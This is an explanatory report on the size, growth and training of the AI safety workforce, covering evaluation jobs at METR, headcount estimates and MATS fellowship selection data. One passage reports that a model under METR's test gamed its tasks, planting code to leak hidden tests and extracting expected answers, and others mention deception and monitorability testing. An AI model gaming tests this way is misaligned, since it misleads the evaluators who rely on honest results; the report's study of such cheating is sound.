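# Scaling up the AI safety workforce under time pressure

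## Who does AI safety work, and what does it mean to scale it up?

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out when they do not. Some people train models to refuse harmful requests, while others study what happens inside neural networks, build monitors for AI systems in use, or test new models for abilities that could do serious harm. These researchers and engineers depend on managers, operations staff and funders, and they work alongside people in law and policy. The field is small and young, and the systems it studies are improving fast. This raises the questions of how quickly hiring and training can increase the number of people able to do this work, and whether more people would get it done in time.

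### The people behind one test

The division of labour is easy to see in the testing of new models, because METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests them, has described most of the jobs in its recruitment adverts. METR studies AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. In June 2026 it published the results of its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

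Nobody can measure "dangerous" directly, so someone first has to decide what to look for. In a 2024 advert, METR sought a researcher to work out which abilities the tests should cover and what properties the tests need. The researcher would work with a threat modelling team, which studies how a capable AI system could cause a catastrophe. One ability METR chose was AI research. METR told applicants for an engineering post that it wants an early warning before AI agents can improve themselves dramatically and so quickly gain other dangerous abilities.

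Engineers design tasks based on that concern, check them against the performance of people who attempt the same work, and run current models on them. They also try different ways of getting the best performance from a model, because a low score may result from a poor set-up rather than the model's lack of ability.

Running the finished tests on each new model release is a separate job. METR calls it evaluation execution, and its job postings (2026) describe it as research execution and software engineering more than research science. According to the advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* (2026), staff connect a model to the software that lets it act as an agent, run it, check the results closely and write them up for readers ranging from regulators to social media users. They also deal with contacts at the AI company. A cloud engineer maintains the computing infrastructure,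 which can involve running many thousands of isolated software environments at once. METR wants at least eight years of professional experience for the cloud engineering post.

Someone then has to interpret the score. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), METR reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had run on the same agent software. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on whether such runs were counted as successes, counted as failures, or excluded, and that decision requires a person who has read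 the transcripts and knows what the measurement is for.

This work also needs a manager. In 2024, METR advertised for someone to recruit and lead the software and research engineers who build the task suites. Operations staff do necessary but easily overlooked work. METR's *Operations Lead* advert, from when the organisation had about 25 people, mentions negotiating contracts, managing outside contractors such as immigration lawyers, and answering staff questions. By November 2026, METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff.

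Donors pay for nearly all of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge, and its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and a British government institute. Its base salaries for evaluation execution run from about $286,000 to $503,000 a year, so hiring one more tester takes a large donation. Grantmakers are the people at philanthropic funders who find, assess and approve such projects. The 2026 overview *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

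The company whose model is being tested also has work to do. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, access to its unedited reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's text before publication, which limited the test's independence. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of its summary.

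All of this work is ongoing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November, had eleven named contributors. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best models solve nearly all of the current time horizon tasks, so METR is building a second set. METR also concedes that it cannot yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require. A testing organisation that stayed the same size would probably fall behind.

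### Four kinds of employer

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, employ their own safety staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of whether the model deceives users, whether it resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards, and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety research and its implementation are separate jobs inside such companies. Researchers try out ideas, and implementers build them into a product without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Implementers need senior engineering skills and access to the company's own systems, so companies fill these posts largely from their existing engineers, which leaves few openings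 for someone fresh from a training programme.

Government institutes test models from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the largest role in the GPT-6 Astra card after OpenAI, assessing both the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it. AISI tests models quickly with automated sets of hundreds of questions, has specialists in a given threat test them in longer sessions, and runs trials to measure whether novices do better at a potentially harmful task with AI help. It does not certify any model as safe. Its newest work uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network for attackers to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security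 Centre when building its recent ranges, drawing on security expertise that few AI researchers have.

Companies test their own models, but AISI has argued that independent evaluators are free of the developer's conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to examine, and that they may find what the developer missed. Outside testing does duplicate some work, because several organisations need people with much the same skills to look at the same model.

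Nonprofits range from METR down to groups of a few people built around one founder's idea. Universities do research and also lend staff to other organizations. When the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began studying how AI affects individuals and society, it chose Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead a team of researchers, engineers and social scientists.

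### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Job titles are a poor guide to what these employers lack, because a "research scientist" in one place does what an "engineer" does in another. MATS instead sorts researchers by what they are good at. The scheme comes from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews conducted for MATS with 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts.

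An iterator runs experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, using each result to choose the next experiment. A connector links theory to experiment and creates new agendas. An amplifier has enough technical knowledge to be useful as a researcher but contributes most by managing people and projects and by communicating. MATS counts its own research managers, who guide and coordinate the researchers on its programme, as amplifiers. In METR's test, the engineers who build and run the tasks look most like iterators and their manager like an amplifier, while the person who decides what is worth testing needs some of a connector's skills.

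Even an inexperienced iterator can help a team that has many experiments to run, but an inexperienced connector tends to contribute little, because the skill comes from long reading and argument with people who already have it. Good connectors are also hard to identify early. One interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. The method most interviewees trusted was a series of long conversations with several experts, usually spread over weeks.

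In 2024, safety teams at frontier companies mostly wanted experienced iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten people also wanted iterators, because their founder was usually a connector who saw little need for another. Organisations began to have a strong need for amplifiers when they reached around twenty people. In late 2025, iterators were still the most sought after, but a majority of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

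MATS, which trains and places researchers, based these types on impressions from interviews, and it warns that they blur with experience. The scheme also leaves out generalists, whom every employer needs and who do operations, programme management or organisation-building rather than research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* splits operations into "hard" work such as finance and law, for which organisations can usually hire from outside the field, and "soft" work such as programme management, for which they usually want someone who already knows the field.

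### Headcount and capacity

The workforce is a stock, and it changes only through flows in and out:

*staff next year = staff this year + entrants − leavers*

By definition, a field grows by the number of people who join minus the number who leave, but this identity is easy to misapply. If a field has 1,000 people and a tenth of them leave each year, it needs 100 newcomers a year to stay the same size and 1,100 to double within a year. A programme that reports its number of graduates is counting possible entrants, some of whom will go elsewhere. A university safety researcher who joins a government institute adds to the institute's headcount but not to the field's, whereas an engineer who comes over from ordinary software work does add to the field. The count also depends on the unit used. Two people who each spend half their week on safety make one full-time equivalent, but a survey of names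 would count two.

Even a perfect headcount would be a poor measure of how much work the field can do. People differ in skill, and newcomers have a ramp-up time, the period between starting a job or training and doing useful work without close supervision. They also take up other people's time during that period. A rough measure of effective capacity is the sum of each person's output, relative to that of an experienced full-time researcher, minus the time experienced people spend supervising.

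Suppose an organisation with 20 experienced researchers loses two and hires ten newcomers, so headcount rises by 40 per cent, to 28. If each newcomer does half the work of an experienced colleague in the first year and takes up a tenth of one's time in supervision, the organisation can do the work of 18 + 5 − 1 = 22 experienced researchers, a gain of 10 per cent. If each newcomer instead does a quarter of the work and takes up a fifth of a colleague's time, the total is 18 + 2.5 − 2 = 18.5, which is less than before the hiring. That loss may be worth accepting if the newcomers stay and there is time for a second year, when they need less help and produce more. The need for supervision also explains why a shortage of experienced mentors can hold back growth even where applicants and money are plentiful.

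Adding up headcount also overstates the gain because it treats people as interchangeable. Ten more engineers do not help METR much if nobody has worked out what to test, and a good set of tasks is no use without someone to keep the servers running. For safety, scaling up the workforce means raising its effective capacity in the right mix of skills, and doing so soon enough to make a difference.

### How much time there is

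Many people in the field expect AI to match the best human researchers within a few years, and in November 2026 some of them moved their forecasts earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the shift to a METR report on how much AI was already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among those who changed their minds. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this on progress in mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He thinks the strengths AI showed there suit AI research even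 better, because a company can measure whether a new training method works and does not need a theory of why.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave roughly a 20 per cent chance that AI systems speeding up AI research will lead to AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even a 20 per cent chance within about two years is a reason for urgency. The disagreement is about whether such systems can keep speeding up research for long with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that they can.

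Research careers develop more slowly than either forecast comfortably allows. Iterators hired from outside the field can need six months or more of further training, according to yams and colleagues, and in most cases the skills for a meaningful contribution take years to build. MATS's research phase lasted ten weeks at the time, so the programme preferred applicants who already had most of the skills they needed. Someone who begins a five-year doctorate at the end of 2026 will finish in late 2031, after Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts and about nine years before Erdil's median. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it would fail should nothing decisive happen that year. He is writing about planning in general, but the point applies to recruitment too.

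## How many people work on AI safety, and how fast is the number growing?

No government or professional body keeps a register of AI safety staff, so the available figures come from individuals who looked up organisations one at a time. Stephen McAleese, whose count others rely on most, estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, draws on his figures to describe growth from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025.

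### A list of organisations

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find, with its founding year and estimated number of staff. He found them through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself. He based each staff estimate, which he called an intuitive guess, on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work.

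The technical list has 70 entries and 645 FTEs, or 620 without the groups that have closed. More than half the entries have five people or fewer. The largest include AISI with 50, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office. A second version of the count has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

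The technical list has at least one clear error. Apart Research, which runs short research events for newcomers, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese acknowledged the error when a reader pointed it out. Correcting it lowers the total by at most 40 people, which matters less than the disputes about whom to count.

### How fast is the field growing?

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21 per cent a year in staff and 24 per cent in organisations. At 21 per cent, the number of staff doubles in

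*ln 2 ÷ ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years.*

His own headline estimates, about 300 people in the technical field in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, imply faster growth, at roughly 26 per cent a year. The two rates differ because they come from different methods, and both methods have problems.

McAleese had only current staff numbers, so he gave each organisation its current size in every year since its founding. All 40 of Anthropic's people therefore appear in 2021, and all 30 of Google DeepMind's in 2010. This makes the early estimates too high and the growth curve too flat. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing such research in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

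For recent years, the same shortcut uses the founding dates on the list to put about 400 technical people in the field in 2022, which implies growth of only about 16 per cent a year to reach 620. That must be too low, because it counts new organisations but ignores hiring by existing ones, and McAleese says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been growing rapidly.

The 26 per cent figure has the opposite weakness. It compares two lists made three years apart, and the second was more thorough, so some of the "new" people may have been there all along. One reader noticed that McAleese's 2022 work put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while his 2025 work put it above 100. The reader argued that if every new count finds people who had already been in the field for years, the true number is probably 50 to 100 per cent higher than the latest count. McAleese replied that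 he had added organisations but had also changed the model. The earlier model assumed that each organisation started near zero and grew linearly, which gives lower numbers for the past. The reader was therefore right to adjust the count upwards, but probably by too much.

McAleese's 2022 forecast fell short because it started too low, so the miss is not evidence that growth has sped up. His model predicted that 484 people would be working on technical AI safety in 2025, and he counted 620. The model's curve passed through only about 200 people in 2022, although his estimate for that year was 300. At the model's growth rate of about 28 per cent a year, 300 people in 2022 would become about 630 by 2025.

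Better counting probably explains less than half of the rise. About 240 of the 620 people, equal to three quarters of the increase since 2022, work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, so the 2022 estimate could not have missed these organisations, although some of their staff will have moved from older groups. The 2022 estimate also included about 80 independent researchers, scattered academics and trainees, most of whom the 2025 list excludes, which makes growth look slower than it was. Real growth seems to have been 20 to 25 per cent a year, or a doubling every three to four years.

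Another reader wondered whether growth was already slowing, because the 2025 points looked flatter than the earlier ones. McAleese replied that he had counted in September, before the year's last organisations had appeared. That is plausible, but it will take another count to confirm it.

The non-technical figures are a worse measure of growth. They rose from about 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, which would be some 70 per cent a year. But McAleese counted researchers in 2022, and in 2025 he also included campaigners and government offices. One critic thought even in 2022 that the right number was nearer 55. Nearly 300 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 count belong to organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organisations have surely hired since, but the wider definition must explain much of the fivefold rise. McAleese found that a straight line fitted the trend for non-technical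 organisations well, which means that they add roughly the same number of people each year and their percentage growth rate is falling.

80,000 Hours says the whole field grew by 3,000 per cent in eight years, or more than 50 per cent a year. This figure has the same defect, because the few dozen people at the start come from a much narrower count than the thousand at the end.

How the field is defined can affect the headcount more than several years of growth. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* estimated that around 400 people worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. It also estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, but described that figure as highly uncertain. Together, the two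 groups total about 1,200 people, more than McAleese found in the whole field over two years later.

### Whom to count

The most serious objection to McAleese's count came from an academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research group. The critic argued that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that the field is much larger and includes many academics who work on technical safety without using that label. The critic also said that the count omitted many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label, and that CHAI had about 18 people, not the 10 McAleese listed.

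McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He said this would miss, for example, a researcher who splits the week between ordinary work on language models and new alignment methods, and that he might add an "other" category. The critic replied that it also misses researchers who work on safety more or less full time but do not belong to a safety organisation. McAleese asked for the names of the Chinese groups so that he could add them.

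Overcounting is mostly on the non-technical side. McAleese lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, but someone who works there said it covers AI ethics and the humanities broadly, with perhaps a quarter of its work on the governance of very powerful AI. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant share at each organisation and offered to lower this estimate. The critic from CHAI accepted that there was some overcounting but expected the people left out to outnumber those wrongly included.

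A narrower definition can also shrink a count. CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were building AI systems in March 2026. That is much lower than earlier estimates because it excludes people who only use AI tools in other jobs. If 5,000 people worldwide worked on safety, they would equal less than 1 per cent of even this lower number.

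### Safety staff at the AI companies

Safety staff at the frontier companies are the hardest to count because the companies publish no figures. McAleese estimated the numbers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly from research agendas and publications, and looked for teams that do technical safety or interpretability full time. He acknowledged that this could miss large numbers of people who work on safety some of the time.

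In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026; reprinted in full in Mint) reported that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, had identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is at most 3.4 per cent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. The columnist, Parmy Olson, turned to Glass.ai after the companies declined to give their own figures. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

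The firm interpreted safety broadly. It included people who align models with human values, keep the systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also checked what people with vague job titles, such as "member of technical staff", worked on. It even included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Some of these people would not be on a company's payroll.

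OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai had estimated 119 people, said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure "materially understates" how many of its staff spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said only that its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said only that it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond.

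The companies benefit from appearing to employ many safety staff, and a claim without a number can't be checked. But their objection has some merit, because a LinkedIn search may well miss an engineer who does safety work by building a safeguard into a product. Still, a count of everyone whose work touches on safety would be a poor measure of how many people could take on a hard alignment problem. The estimate of 373 is a rough count of people with a visible safety role, and it is the best such count available.

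### Checking the list against newer figures

McAleese's entries for a few employers can be compared with other figures. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams, and says on its home page that it is growing quickly. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which carries a New York Times report from May 2026, gives a lower figure, roughly 100 employees in total. Either way, the institute probably has more people than the 75 on McAleese's two lists.

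| Employer | McAleese, September 2025 | Another figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 technical | 119 safety staff, March 2026 | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical | more than 40 on the safety team | a reader of McAleese's count |
| AISI | 50 technical, 25 governance | more than 100 technical, plus other teams | AISI |
| CHAI | 10 technical | about 18 technical | an academic at CHAI |
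| METR | 31 technical | 25 technical, 7 operations, plus leaders and policy staff, November 2026 | METR's staff list |
| Leverhulme Centre | 25 non-technical | perhaps a quarter of that | an employee |

The newer or better-informed figure is higher in four of the six rows, and in two of those it is at least double. METR is an exception. McAleese's figure of 31 is close to METR's technical and operations staff combined, so he may have counted people who do not do research. The similar totals also suggest that METR, one of the best-known organisations in the field, has hardly grown in a year.

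The largest corrections are to the numbers for the companies and AISI. McAleese's two lists have 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Replacing them with Glass.ai's 373, and doubling AISI's technical staff to 100, raises his total from about 1,100 to about 1,400. The new total mixes dates and definitions, and it still leaves out the academics and the Chinese groups. If everyone Glass.ai found does technical work, the same changes bring his technical count to about 950.

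Another comparison suggests that even 1,400 is low. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have to be former BlueDot students, which is hard to believe. The field is probably considerably larger than that, and BlueDot probably also defines an AI safety role broadly.

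### The size of the field in late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a new census in 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says the organisation has commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster, but they remain unpublished. From his own knowledge of the field, he is "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands, though he offers no list to support this. He thinks most other risks from AI get less attention, so the wider field would not be many times larger.

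If McAleese's count of 620 technical FTEs in September 2025 grew by 16 to 26 per cent a year, it would have reached about 750 to 830 by December 2026. That is a modest pace for a field that may have little time. At 21 per cent a year, the number of technical staff would rise by less than half in the roughly two years that Patel allows before AI matches the best human AI researchers. The field would also gain only about 130 technical staff in the first year after the count, although training programmes expect to produce around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 alone. The next count should show a jump unless most of those fellows go elsewhere or were already in the field.

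The field currently has between about 750 and a few thousand people. The lower figure is an estimate of full-time equivalents in technical work at organisations known for AI safety, assuming growth has continued at the slowest plausible rate. The upper figure covers everyone whose main job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, whether or not the work is technical, including company staff with no safety title and academics in departments that have never used the term "AI safety".

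## How well do training programmes select and prepare new researchers?

People usually enter technical AI safety by taking a short course, then doing a fellowship, then getting a job. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term programme in which a mentor, who is an experienced researcher, sets and supervises a newcomer's research project. Many people skip a step, and others apply for the same step several times.

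### From a first course to a first job

People often start with BlueDot Impact's online courses, which take roughly 30 hours and cover the main arguments about AI risk and the main lines of research. Participants mostly read and hold discussions in small groups. They need no research experience and are not paid. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the engineering to people who can already program. Over about five weeks in London, they build and train small language models, look at what happens inside them, and write tests for larger ones.

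Fellowships replace exercises with a real project. MATS places each fellow in a "stream", a small group whose mentors share a research agenda. In autumn 2026 it paid fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, and MATS (2026) has announced that its next cohort will be longer and better paid. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it. The newest of the three programmes is a pilot from OpenAI (2026), which expects each fellow to finish with a paper, benchmark or dataset. Its stipend matches Anthropic's, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's report on the launch, *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026).

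| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Supervision and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, from January 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | mentors from AI companies and nonprofits |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | four months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | Anthropic researchers |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 to February 2027 | $3,850 a week | up to $15,000 a month | OpenAI researchers; credits for using its models, but no internal systems |

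OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems, so they can practise doing safety research but not implementing it in products. Also, not every fellowship place adds a safety researcher. Anthropic's programme initially covered only safety, but *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) lists five workstreams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning.

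The route also takes longer than the programmes themselves. MATS's January cohort finishes on 10 April 2027, seven months after applications closed on 6 September 2026. OpenAI's fellowship finishes nine months after its application deadline. Someone who takes a course and ARENA first will probably take about a year to start applying for jobs.

### More fellows than the field seems to absorb

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and guesses that policy and governance fellowships produce several hundred a year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Some programmes still do not fill all their places.

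These acceptance rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away. Someone who applies to six programmes and gets into one adds five rejections to the figures, even though the field has not turned that person away. A person who does two fellowships in a year may also appear twice in the total.

MATS runs three cohorts a year of about 120 people each, which is less than a fifth of all fellows. It has by far the most published evidence of any programme, but its results don't necessarily apply to the others. If three quarters of 2,000 fellows took jobs in technical safety, the field would gain 1,500 people a year, about twice the technical workforce on McAleese's count. Even allowing for people he missed and fellows who already worked in the field, the less famous programmes probably place a far smaller share of their fellows than MATS does.

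### What the alumni figures show

MATS has reported that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations in the field. It now puts the share working in AI safety at 75 per cent for alumni from before 2026. If the share among the older alumni is still 80 per cent, the share among the 2025 cohorts must be well below the average. It would be about 65 per cent if those cohorts made up a third of all alumni. Recent fellows may still be looking for work, or some older alumni may have left the field. Chris Clay, who collected alumni figures from several programmes, also found a share of about 80 per cent but warned that the number may be unreliable.

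Even a good placement rate, such as 80 per cent, does not measure a programme's effect. Suppose 90 people from a cohort of 120 get safety jobs, but 60 of them would have done so anyway. The programme has then added only 30 people. It may have added fewer if its fellows took posts that other suitable applicants would have filled, though the employers may have got better staff.

Many MATS fellows were probably on their way into the field already. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026), 32 of the 86 fellows studied from cohort 9 had a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation, so more than a third knew someone in the field before the fellowship began. Reviewers also scored applicants on their motivation to work on safety. When a programme selects people who want a safety career, many of them will end up in one, whatever it teaches. For the same reason, MATS's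 results can't be fairly compared with BlueDot's. About one in seven BlueDot students now has a full-time safety role, but most were only finding out about the subject when they took the course.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply. The employer figures are also hard to use. Among the 18 respondents from the latest group, 100 per cent are listed under frontier companies and 94 per cent under AI safety organisations, so nearly all of them must have been counted in both categories.

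The more useful question was what MATS had done for its alumni. Better research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS's written summary ranks connections and credentials above skill, which is true only if connections and credentials are counted together. By the alumni's account, a good part of the benefit was becoming visible to employers. Making people visible is different from teaching them and takes much less time, but it can still help the field when an employer would otherwise leave a post empty for lack of a candidate it trusts.

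Publication rates look similar across the two best-documented programmes. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), 203 of the 295 fellows listed from cohorts 5 to 8 (69 per cent) had at least one publication after the programme. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35 per cent of past fellows later joined the company to work full time on safety. In its first cohort, of 10 to 15 people, over 80 per cent produced papers, but the current total includes people who have had less time to publish. Time matters a great deal, as only 12 of 87 fellows from MATS's cohort 9 had published about six months on. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS found that a thin publication record was still an obstacle for over 60 per cent of fellows when the programme ended.

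A fair test of the fellowship's effect would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. In cohort 10, mentors put 189 applicants on their lists. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63, who had also passed every stage, on a waiting list. If 75 per cent of the fellows and 60 per cent of the waiting-list group were in safety jobs two years later, the fellowship's effect would be nearer 15 percentage points than 75. MATS's survey, ratings and publication records cover only the people who got in, so they don't allow this comparison.

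### How MATS chooses its fellows

Few employers publish evidence on how well their selection works. MATS (2026) has released 31 short analyses of cohorts 6 to 10, which are the best evidence available on how programmes pick safety researchers. The analyses are unsigned and rough in places, and some of their summaries contradict their own tables.

Cohort 10, which ran in summer 2026, was the first with a fully central review. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For empirical research, the largest track, the formula was

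*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.*

MATS's measure of technical execution combined machine learning, software engineering and mathematics. MATS also multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.85 or 0.60 when their experience was less closely related to the projects on offer. Applicants who got through then applied to particular streams. The mentors of those streams read the applications, interviewed some applicants or set them work tests, and ranked those they wanted.

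MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the opening screen, 804 reached the mentors, 519 got a work test, an interview or similar attention, and 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. Even MATS is therefore less selective than the programmes with acceptance rates below 3 per cent. Screening by language models' scores removed nearly 1,200 people, more than any other step, so it matters whether those scores measure anything useful.

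The scores tend to agree with mentors' choices. When an empirical applicant whom mentors ranked is compared with one they did not, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82 per cent of the time. But low scorers never reached a mentor, so part of that agreement is automatic. Among applicants who did reach mentors, the figure drops to 68 per cent, where 50 would be chance. For a separate test of research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, the figure was 63 per cent, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026). Applicants who cheated on this test scored well, but mentors rarely picked them.

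### Which scores predict good research?

Agreement with mentors at the application stage is useful only if the mentors are right. For cohorts 7 to 9, MATS could compare application scores with the ratings mentors gave fellows after working with them.

The coding test was a poor predictor of how mentors rated fellows. MATS used the same commercial test, from the company CodeSignal, in all three cohorts, and applicants who did well on it were much more likely to get in. However, MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) reports that among those admitted, the correlations between test scores and mentor ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked fellows exactly as their mentors did, and 0 that it didn't help predict the ratings.

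MATS takes this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight. The evidence doesn't fully support that, because everyone in the comparison had already passed selection. An applicant admitted with a weak coding score usually has some other strength that the mentor rates highly, which can hide a real link between coding and research or make it look negative. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed, and *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* repeats his warning. MATS can conclude only that a higher coding score is no reason to prefer one strong applicant to another. It still gives applicants for empirical research a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

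In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), all the application information together did better, though not consistently, accounting for 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34 per cent in cohort 8 and 26 per cent in cohort 9. These figures overstate how well the application predicts ratings, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows. With around nine pieces of information per person, as in the later two cohorts, random numbers would "explain" about 15 per cent of the variation. The standard adjustment for this reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 24 per cent and 12 per cent, and the last two correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3.

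Whether a fellow would publish was somewhat easier to predict. When a fellow who went on to publish was paired with one who did not, the one who published had the better application in 72 to 78 per cent of pairs, depending on the cohort. MATS fitted and tested the prediction on the same few people, however, so the true figures are probably lower. The best single predictor in cohorts 8 and 9 was the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publications. People who have published tend to publish again, so they are a safe choice, but they may not be the people a training programme helps most.

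References were less useful for selecting fellows than their reputation suggests. Fellows in cohort 9 with a referee from an AI safety organisation received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others, but the referee's background did not help predict ratings once MATS accounted for reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest. Both gaps are uncertain because the comparison included only 86 people.

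In Cohort 10, 87 applicants completed a five-hour engineering task set by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly, which provided an external check on MATS's score. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* (2026) reports a correlation of +0.05 between that score and the task result, with a plausible range from −0.17 to +0.26. All 87 had already cleared a high bar, which lowers the correlation, but a score that was very good at identifying research engineers should still have correlated more strongly with the result.

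Part of the problem is how programmes measure success. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) finds that one general impression accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate the fellow higher on all four. Reviewers also grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme, and their grades barely agree with the mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) reports correlations between the two of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in successive cohorts, and a correlation of about zero between the plan grades and later publications. No application form could predict both assessments well when they agree so little.

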